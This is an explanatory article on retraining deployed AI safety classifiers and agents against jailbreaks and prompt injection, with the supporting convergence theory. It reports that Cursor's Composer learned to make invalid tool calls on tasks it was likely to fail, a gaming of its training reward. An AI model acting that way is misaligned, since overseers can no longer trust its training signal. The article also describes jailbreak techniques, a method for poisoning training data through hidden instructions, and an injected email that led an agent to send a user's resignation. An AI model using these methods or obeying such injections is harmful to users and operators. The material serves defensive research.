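# Retraining deployed AI models on adversarial inputs: stability, poisoning and rollback

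## What it means to retrain a deployed model on attacks

Adaptive retraining means repeatedly updating a deployed machine-learning model with data from its own use, including attacks against it. Operators of spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots do this because attackers change their methods after a model's release, and a model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed becomes less effective against new attacks. Each update fixes some weaknesses but also makes the next version depend on data that outsiders helped to write.

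Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a classifier, a second model that passes or blocks each prompt. A user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce content that its training or guards should make it refuse. In this case, the user writes the forbidden request as a scene from a play. The classifier passes the prompt, the chatbot answers, and the company notices a day later. The company then trains a new version of the classifier on that prompt and deploys the new version.

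Doing this every week raises three questions. Do the successive versions stabilize, or does each update create the next problem? Can an outsider manipulate the process to control what the classifier learns? Can the company undo an update that turns out to be harmful?

### The update cycle

The update cycle is the sequence of collecting, labelling, training, testing, releasing and monitoring that produces one new version. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such a cycle in practice for the classifiers that guard some Claude models.

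In the first stage, serving, anyone with an account can send a prompt, so outsiders write nearly all of the classifier's input. The classifier also has to decide quickly enough not to delay the conversation, which limits how large and thorough it can be.

Flagging means picking out of that traffic the prompts that the classifier got wrong. Slower models can do part of this afterwards. Anthropic runs monitoring classifiers offline, where they can outperform the live ones because they can take longer to respond. It also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work across the questions in a dangerous field, and it hires vendors to watch public forums and black markets. All of these channels take in material from outside the company. Bounty hunters write their own reports, and an attacker who wants a prompt to be noticed can make it conspicuous.

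Staff or another model can then label each flagged prompt. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cycle in which a submitted jailbreak proceeds only if a judge model classifies it as harmful and still aimed at its original goal. The attacker in that study cannot change the labels or the harmless training examples. Many services give outsiders more control than that, for example through a "report spam" button that lets users do the labelling.

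One prompt is very little to train on, so the company uses synthetic expansion, the generation of many training examples from a few observed attacks. It has a language model generate variations on the play-scene prompt, with other plots and other requests. This increases outside influence, because the attacker's text is the input to the expansion model. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, each submitted jailbreak became three training examples on average, so an attacker needed only 18 submissions to account for about 1 percent of a training set of 6,000, a share called the poisoning rate.

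The other half of those 6,000 examples were harmless prompts, which are needed to keep the classifier from blocking everything that looks unusual. Outsiders can't control the training run directly, but they have little need to if they wrote part of its data.

Testing and release take longer than training. Anthropic says it takes 30 to 40 minutes to build a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, with further delays, sometimes of days, before the new version reaches production. The company chooses the tests, but if it draws them from the same flagged traffic as the training data, anyone who influenced that data has also influenced the tests.

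After release, the company monitors complaints, error rates and new attacks. Users and attackers adjust to the new version, so the traffic that starts the next cycle is partly a reaction to the last one. If the update proves harmful, the company alone decides whether to restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model's parameters. But the flagged prompts are still stored, and a later training run on them can bring the fault back.

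### Online updates, periodic retraining and live reinforcement learning

The company in the example retrains in batches. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) compares this with a faster method, online updating, in security systems such as biometric log-ins, where the way a legitimate user walks may change over the years. With online updates, the system adjusts the classifier slightly whenever a new item comes in. With periodic retraining, it stores items in a buffer and trains a new classifier after a fixed interval, or as soon as performance falls below a threshold. The buffer gives the operator a chance to inspect the data before retraining, which an online system lacks unless its operator adds a similar pause. The defence proposed in *Curie* is a filter between the buffer and the retraining step.

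Reinforcement learning on live use dispenses with labelled examples. It works from a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase, and computes that score from what users do. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works in Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

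0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25 percent. Training on this reward pushes the model to stay silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

The method forces a fast cycle. To find out how to change the parameters, it averages, over many suggestions, the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability that the model gave to each suggestion. This average points in the right direction only if the suggestions came from the version now in training. After one update the old data no longer qualify, and Cursor has to deploy the new version to get fresh ones, which according to Jain took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. For Composer, Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer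 through real-time RL*, give a figure of about five hours, including a run of tests for regressions before each release. (A regression is an input or attack that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.)

Such speed was unusual in September 2025, when Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Users' reactions also replace labels, which lets outsiders influence the model, and no one reviews those reactions individually before they change the parameters.

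### Fixes that leave the parameters alone

Retraining is only one way the company could respond to the play-scene prompt, and seldom the quickest. The company could instead blocklist a telltale phrase from the prompt or change the written instructions that the chatbot receives with every conversation. Either fix can take effect almost at once, and the company can reverse it by deleting a line. But both have limited reach. For example, a blocklist stops only the wording on it, so an attacker who turns the play into a radio drama gets through again.

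Anthropic says that if jailbreaks became too common, it might add other layers, including regular-expression filters, which match patterns of characters. It says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may require new techniques that take weeks or months.

Operators can both retrain a model and improve the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes defending an agent that clicks and types inside a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in content that a model processes are meant to override the instructions it received. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new injections, then trained a new checkpoint of the agent against them. It also used the attack records to look for improvements in monitoring, in the safety instructions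 placed in the model's context and in system-wide safeguards. Attacks generated in-house give outsiders less opportunity to influence the training data than attacks collected from traffic, but OpenAI says it can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same loop.

Retraining gives the model new parameters, which can change its behaviour on any input, whereas a blocklist entry can misfire only on inputs that contain the listed phrase. This wider reach is how retraining catches the radio drama, but it also means retraining can break behaviour that nobody was checking.

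### Attacking this version and attacking the next

An adversarial input is an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden result. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The play-scene prompt starts out as an adversarial input because it exploits the existing classifier without changing it.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish evasion from poisoning by when each happens and what the attacker must control. Evasion, their term for attacks with adversarial inputs, happens after deployment and requires control over the model's inputs. Poisoning happens during training and requires control over some of the training data, with or without control of the labels. A backdoor, a planted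 weakness that shows only when an input contains a particular feature, generally requires both kinds of control, because the attacker has to plant the feature first and present it later.

Evasion and poisoning also use different inputs. In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) built an imitation of an online service that sorts texts into subjective and objective, using the labels it returned. The free account allowed 1,000 calls a day, so they used them on the texts about which the imitation was least certain. With about 1,100 training texts, the imitation disagreed with the service on at most 19 percent of either class, compared with 31 percent when they picked texts at random. To evade the service, their attacker looks for texts that the imitation places near the boundary between the classes, which the real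 service is likely to misclassify. To poison it, the attacker picks texts far from the boundary, flips their labels and submits them as training data.

That second attack needs a way into the training set, and adaptive retraining provides one. Once the company trains on prompts from its own traffic, anyone who can send a prompt has some chance of adding to the training data. The NIST taxonomy lists these two capabilities separately, but here the first can lead to the second.

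A single submission can both pass the labelling check and poison the training data. Huang and colleagues add a prompt injection to a working jailbreak, with instructions for the expansion model that apply only when it is asked for variations of the text. The condition is not met when the judge model checks the submission, so the jailbreak works as usual and counts as a genuine attack. If the expansion model then follows the instructions, it writes what the attacker has specified, such as ordinary questions that mention a competitor's product. These questions enter the training set as attacks, and the next classifier learns to block harmless messages from customers who name that product. The labelling check does not prevent this, because the submission really is a jailbreak.

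### Counting the errors

Whether an update has helped depends on two rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier wrongly passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical example, the company receives 10,000 prompts in a day, 200 of them attacks, and runs both the old and the new classifier on all of them.

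| Classifier and prompts | Blocked | Passed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 200 attacks | 170 | 30 | 15% false negatives |
| Old version, 9,800 harmless prompts | 98 | 9,702 | 1% false positives |
| New version, 200 attacks | 194 | 6 | 3% false negatives |
| New version, 9,800 harmless prompts | 294 | 9,506 | 3% false positives |

The new version blocks 24 more attacks and 196 more harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts blocked rose by two percentage points, and because harmless prompts outnumber attacks 49 to 1, most of the prompts the new classifier blocks are now harmless.

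Anthropic faced a tradeoff of this kind when it trained a classifier on expanded attacks. The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, and the company expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to lower it again. Operators cannot let such increases accumulate. Huang and colleagues point out that a classifier with a high false positive rate is unusable in practice, and that an operator may respond by relaxing the blocking threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through. An attacker can therefore weaken a defence by causing it to block too many harmless inputs.

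### What the flagged data leave out

The company never sees the whole table. The 30 attacks that the old version missed are among the 9,732 prompts it passed, and the company learns only of those that people or other systems find. If it learns of 10, it will count 10 misses in 180 known attacks and estimate the old version's false negative rate at below 6 percent, when the true rate is 15 percent.

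Those 10 are also an unrepresentative third of the misses, because they are the ones that a monitoring model could recognise or that a person had a reason to report. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks of higher quality and wider reach, which is sensible but tilts the reports towards that sort. An attacker with a private jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a seller may forgo the bounty and deal only with discreet buyers. Anthropic thinks neither case is likely to give anyone lasting access, partly because so many other people are searching for the same weaknesses. It also plans to watch for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays. The argument is reasonable, but flagged data cannot confirm it, because a jailbreak that escapes both the monitors and the other searchers does not appear in that data.

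Operators also introduce selection when they clean the data. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Failed tasks that ended in an invalid call therefore never received a negative reward, and Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

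Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from red teaming (attacks made at the owner's invitation to find weaknesses) and split them by date. Training a classifier on expanded versions of the earlier half cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, from 11 to 0.53 percent on the later half. This is a large gain against attacks the classifier had not been trained on, but both halves came from people who were handing over their attacks. The result is much weaker evidence of how well the classifier would stop people who do not share theirs.

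## How observed attacks are turned into an improved defence

Peng, Michael and colleagues introduced the method behind that test in *Rapid Response* (2024). They were pessimistic about fixed defences because computer-vision researchers had made little headway on adversarial inputs in a decade, and attackers had broken some of the strongest defences for language models within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and use the first few they catch to block others of the same kind.

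### From one jailbreak to a new classifier

The method starts with a jailbreak that has already worked. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer once it is complete, even though no check was fast enough to stop it before it reached the user. In their experiments, a large language model made that judgement.

The next step is synthetic expansion. Peng and colleagues gave another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, and told it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and then write a new prompt applying it to that request. They ran this 1,000 times for each strategy. The resulting prompts share a technique but contain many different requests, so a classifier trained on them is less likely to learn the original jailbreak's topic instead of its technique.

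Some expansions of observed attacks go wrong. One was meant to ask how to make a bomb, but it kept only the jailbreak's framing and asked how to use household items to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Training a classifier to treat such a text as an attack can push it towards blocking harmless questions.

The third step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The model here was Llama Guard 2, a classifier that processes each prompt before the chatbot does. The new training set contained 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of queries people sent to ChatGPT.

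Last comes calibration. The classifier gives each prompt *x* a score *s*(*x*) and blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold *t*. If the old version blocked a share *r* of harmless prompts, the operator chooses *t* for the new version so that

share of harmless prompts with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* = *r*.

Without this step, a classifier could seem to improve just by blocking more prompts, harmful or not. In the hypothetical table above, calibration would raise the new version's threshold until it blocked 1 percent of harmless prompts instead of 3, and some of the 24 extra attacks it caught would probably get through again.

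Peng and colleagues calibrated on the training prompts, so the match on new prompts was only approximate, and refusals of harmless WildChat queries rose slightly. They also note that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier learning what ordinary WildChat queries look like. A steady refusal rate on everyday chat is also weak evidence about specialised subjects, such as the advanced biology questions that Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked more often.

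### What the benchmark measured

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to compare defences. It contains six jailbreak strategies, each in a form that the defence may learn from and in a variant held back for the test.

| Strategy | Known form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the chatbot complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
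| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

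Each strategy was run on 300 harmful requests: 100 for training, 100 for testing the known form and 100 for testing the variant. The target chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each behind the same classifier.

Fine-tuning was compared with four other ways of using the expanded attacks. One had a language model write regular expressions that matched them. Another trained a simple statistical classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A third left Llama Guard 2 unchanged but showed it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. The last added a reminder to the end of the user's prompt to steer the chatbot away from complying.

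Fine-tuning did best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent (more than 240-fold) on the known forms and by 93.6 percent (more than 15-fold) on the unseen variants, averaged over the three chatbots. Regular expressions also cut attack success more than 15-fold on the known forms, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

Peng and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but the design of the two defences suggests one. For the first, they had a language model write a regular expression for each attack, checked that it matched that attack, and blocked any later prompt that matched any of the expressions. An expression written to catch long runs of character codes will not match Morse code. The second defence fine-tunes Llama Guard 2, a language model already trained to recognise harmful requests in many wordings. Fine-tuning changes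 how the model classifies a whole prompt, so what it learns from a request hidden inside a program can carry over to one hidden inside a paragraph.

The number of expansions mattered more than the quality of the model that generated them. Fine-tuning without expansions left an average attack success rate of 12 percent across known forms and variants. Using 1,000 expansions per strategy reduced that rate by almost 90 percent, to about 1.3 percent. Replacing the weakest expansion model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced the rate by only about 40 percent, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

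Peng and colleagues made the comparison without expansion fair by repeating the observed jailbreaks until the training set was equally large, so the extra benefit came from variety. A classifier can memorise the wording of one prompt repeated a thousand times, but a thousand prompts on different topics have little in common except the technique. Even a modest model can generate varied prompts, which may be why using a stronger one added less.

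Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so the experiment didn't test attacks designed to evade the new classifier. They warn that attackers who know how rapid response works may find ways to exploit it. They also think the method suits cases in which each failure does little harm, since the defence improves only after an attack has succeeded.

### Updates in production

Anthropic adopted rapid response for the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 against requests for help with biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company will rank discovered jailbreaks by severity and apply rapid response to them. The paper cites the results on expansion as an important part of the case that Anthropic can fix jailbreaks as quickly as its safety policy requires. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still lists rapid response among the company's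 safeguards.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record. It follows a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, through six updates between April and June 2026. The guardrail is a small classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of customers' language models. Each update began when Sangfor's security staff confirmed a failure and collected at least 30 examples of it. Some failures involved new jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. Others involved harmful subjects that the guardrail had never been trained on, such as helping people to gamble.

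When attacks used a new technique, such as writing in classical Chinese, a language model derived rewriting rules from the examples and applied them to a stock of harmful and harmless requests. The training set therefore contained both attacks and harmless requests in classical Chinese. When attacks concerned a new subject, such as gambling, the harmless examples covered the same subject, for instance by requesting material that discourages gambling. Each round produced about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

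The system then ran the deployed guardrail eight times on every example. It kept every example the guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, and a smaller share of the rest. It trained a new version on these and on everything kept from earlier rounds.

Ming and colleagues scored each version with F1, a measure that penalises missed attacks and false alarms together:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of harmful inputs the guardrail blocks, FP the number of harmless inputs it blocks, and FN the number of harmful inputs it lets through. On the scale below, 100 means no errors.

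| Threat, in order of update | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
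| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Every update fixed the threat it addressed, and later updates did not undo the fix. But the second and third columns are close together, because retraining of this kind does little against threats that staff have not yet found. Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score on requests disguised as mathematics by only about 11 points, and the sixth round, which addressed them directly, raised it by another 28.

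An update can help mainly by reducing false positives, as it did for role-play. The original version already caught 97 percent of role-play attacks, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play. The update cut that false positive rate to under 2 percent and left the detection rate almost unchanged.

A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

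Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, whose own traffic supplied most of the test data. Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail's final version on published attacks that resembled the three jailbreak techniques, and it scored between 92 and 97. The guardrail is therefore unlikely to have learned only the habits of Sangfor's customers.

An update can fix only failures that a person or system has detected. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, a fixed guardrail, caught 72 percent of plain harmful prompts but only 50, 20 and 12 percent of those disguised with three techniques absent from its training. The paper proposes a guardrail that retrains when prompts look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested this guardrail on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, it scored 18.8 because the prompts looked like ordinary traffic and never triggered an update.

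### Finding attacks before anyone uses them

Both rapid response and Sangfor's system usually act only after an attack has succeeded. Even one successful attack may be unacceptable for an agent that can send emails or move money, so OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser agent generates attacks inside the company.

The automated attacker in that loop is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model can revise and retest the draft several times before producing a final version. OpenAI hides the reasoning records from outsiders, so its own attacker has information that a real attacker would lack.

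Reinforcement learning suits this search for attacks because an attack often succeeds only at the end of a long task. Some of the attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When OpenAI retrains the agent on these injections, it prioritises the attacks that currently work. It has released one retrained version to all Atlas users. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports. But its post gives no attack success rates before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

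Pairing an automated attacker with training against its discoveries is now common practice in industry and research, according to *PIPETTE* (2026).

### Who supplies the attacks

An internal attacker model and an outside contributor can submit identical text for different purposes. The attacker model searches for whatever earns the reward OpenAI has chosen. It may miss whole classes of attack, or find flaws in the simulator that the real agent does not share, but it is not trained to influence what the next version learns. An outside contributor may try to do so, as Huang and colleagues did by hiding instructions to the expansion model in working jailbreaks.

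People whom the company invites fall between these two. Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute built a system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one. Anthropic explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it is using the result to improve its defences. A known partner with a reputation to protect is a safer source than an anonymous account, though the company still has to trust the partner's tools and data.

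Operators can also draw on published research. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to a reference library, without retraining a model. These searches give early warning of published techniques. The guardrail uses a dataset's popularity as a rough guide to its quality, but anyone can publish a dataset, and popularity is weak evidence that the publisher had good intentions.

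Relying only on internal attacks would avoid most of the poisoning risk, but the company would miss techniques that real attackers have found and its own model has not. Most developers seem to accept the risk. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes the industry as combining internal red teaming with paid bounties and testing by government institutes. Sangfor draws on customers' reports and security forums, and its staff confirm every failure before a round begins. Ming and colleagues say this check keeps the system hard to poison, but they did not test this with an attacker.

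### Attackers who adapt

Training on a fixed collection of attacks can make a model seem safer than it is. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) points to StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences that train models on prepared injections. Attackers get past both by tuning their injections against the finished model. Training teaches the model to resist the prepared injections but doesn't expose it to attacks that adapt to its behaviour.

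Newer systems train the attacker and the agent together, so that each improves against the other. ARLAS, which *AdvSim2Real* reviews, trains its agent against every earlier checkpoint of the attacker. *CoER* (2026) also trains against current and past attackers, then uses the retained attackers to find remaining weaknesses and trains on successful responses to them. An agent trained only against the latest attacker could lose its resistance to earlier methods. Even with past attackers included, the agent trains only against attackers that the training process can produce.

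Anthropic does not assume that any repair will hold for good. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The estimate depends on how often new jailbreaks appear as well as on how fast the company responds. If each one stays usable for *R* days and the next appears *G* days after the repair, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

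*R* / (*R* + *G*).

With a hypothetical response time of five days, a share of 10 to 20 percent requires 20 to 45 days between a repair and the next public jailbreak. Anthropic's evidence that such gaps are plausible came from a public challenge on earlier classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

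Later testing found weaknesses that more training examples would not have fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers beat Anthropic's earlier system in two ways. Some scattered a harmful request across an innocent-looking document and had the chatbot reassemble it. Others had the chatbot answer in code words. The system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier never saw the prompt. If the prompt tells the chatbot to call a chemical by the name of a food flavouring, the answer looks harmless on its own, however many attacks the classifier has trained on.

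Anthropic responded by giving one classifier both the prompt and the answer, without special training for the new role. Red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system, or about 19 per million. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, or about 9 per million. Two cases are too few for a precise rate. The two systems also guarded different chatbots, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

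The change increased the compute needed to run the classifier by about 50 percent. Anthropic then built a version that needs less compute, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but only after substantial effort and with automated tools.

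A later version added classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this version without finding a universal jailbreak of that quality, and it flagged only 0.05 percent of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues still recommend regular human red teaming, because a developer who relies on synthetic tests alone can fit the defence to a limited set of cases.

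Attacks that still succeed can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two scattering and disguising attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. The gap between those two figures worries them because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

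## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

The fixes in Sangfor's six updates lasted, but six rounds are too few to show what happens after sixty. This is because attackers react to every new version, and their reactions become training data. Researchers study such loops as performative prediction.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with an example. A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model on loan records, it trains on outcomes that the old model helped to produce. The operator of a jailbreak classifier has a similar problem.

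### The condition for convergence

Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the operator deploys that model. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example z. Perdomo and colleagues describe regular retraining as repeated risk minimisation, in which the operator deploys a model, collects data, finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys them, and repeats the process.

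θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model whose parameters stay the same when the operator deploys it and retrains on the resulting data. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters of two versions are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*:

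W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the examples in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If nobody reacts to the model, ε is zero.

The smoothness β limits how strongly training reacts to the data. If an example moves by a distance *d*, the gradient of its loss changes by at most β*d*. The same limit applies when the parameters move by *d* instead.

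If the loss has strong convexity γ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2 as the parameters θ change. When γ is positive, the average loss therefore has a single lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

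To see why, suppose two versions have parameters a distance of 1 apart and each is retrained on the data it produces. The two datasets differ by at most ε, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most εβ. This difference shifts the minimum of the average loss, much as tilting a bowl shifts its lowest point. The shift is smaller when the loss curves more sharply, and with curvature γ it is at most εβ/γ. The retrained versions are therefore at most εβ/γ apart, so retraining brings them closer together if εβ/γ is less than 1. In that case, if one version is the stable point, which retraining leaves unchanged, the other must move towards it.

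Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that this rate is the best possible without further assumptions, because in some problems the distance shrinks no faster. Full convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so in practice, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, operators stop once parameter changes fall below a chosen size.

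If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line in θ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is lowest at one end of this range, and even a slight tilt the other way moves the lowest point to the opposite end. If deploying each version causes such a tilt, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model. Adding a penalty on large parameters, as is common in machine learning, gives the loss some curvature and can prevent this.

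Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and never settled when they could change a lot.

### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature *x*, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*x*. The true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, so the coin partly follows the prediction. With squared error as the loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss once its effect on the coin is included has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

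Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When *x* is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75 percent, which is correct. The best model predicts 83 percent when the true probability is 77 percent. This overconfidence makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Retraining the best model on the data it produces would correct the overconfidence and lead back, over several rounds, to the slightly worse stable model.

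The gap is small here because the reaction is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and a best model are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* measures how quickly the loss changes with the data, so a stronger reaction allows a larger gap. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from the best ones, and propose searching directly for the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it.

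Stability is a limited goal for a jailbreak classifier. Retraining may settle on a classifier that is good at blocking the attacks it provokes, even if a different classifier would have provoked fewer or less harmful attacks. Retraining on the latest traffic would not reveal this, because that traffic contains only reactions to the current classifier.

### Overshooting and running away

A model with one parameter shows two ways in which retraining can fail to settle. Suppose a classifier learns a single number θ, its estimate of how much longer jailbreak prompts are than ordinary ones, in hundreds of words. Attackers find out roughly what the classifier expects and adjust, so the true average after deployment becomes 1 + εθ. If the operator trains on squared error, the new estimate equals that average:

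θ(next) = 1 + εθ.

When the classifier expects long prompts, attackers write longer ones if ε is positive and shorter ones if ε is negative. In this example γ and β are equal, so the theorem guarantees convergence when ε is between −1 and 1. The table compares full updates with updates that move only halfway from the old estimate to the new one, both starting from θ = 0.

| Reaction | Full updates | Half-way updates |
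|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2 | 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, approaching 2 more slowly |
| ε = 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, running away | 0.5, 1.05, 1.655, running away more slowly |
| ε = −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, swinging ever wider | 0.5, 0.45, 0.455, settling near 0.45 |

Half-way updates cure the swing but not the runaway. If each update moves a fraction η of the way, it multiplies the distance from the stable point by

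1 − η(1 − ε).

With ε = −1.2, a full update multiplies the distance from the stable point by −1.2, so each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. A half-way update multiplies the distance by −0.1, which almost removes it. With ε = 1.2, the factor is 1.2 for a full update and 1.1 for a half-way update. It stays above 1 however small the updates are, because attackers push the estimate further in the direction it is already moving.

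The theorem does not distinguish these cases, because its ε measures only the size of the reaction. Khorsandi and colleagues find that keeping each new version close to the last gives no better worst-case rate than ordinary retraining. This fits the table, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover positive reactions, and smaller updates only slow convergence when the reaction is positive.

Smaller updates also have a drawback when they work. After the first half-way update, the classifier has learned only half of what the data showed, and attackers can exploit the remaining gap until the next release. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, point out that a model changes the data only when it is deployed, so an operator can train many intermediate versions without provoking a reaction. Overshooting depends on how far the deployed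 model moves at each release, so training less often is not a substitute for smaller updates.

Stopping runaway retraining requires data that depend less on the deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses retraining when a share α of the data does not depend on the deployed model. The factor εβ/γ then becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so retraining can settle even when the rest of the data depend strongly on the model. Suppose half the attackers in the example ignore the classifier and the other half react with ε = 1.2. The update becomes θ(next) = 1 + 0.6θ, which settles at 2.5.

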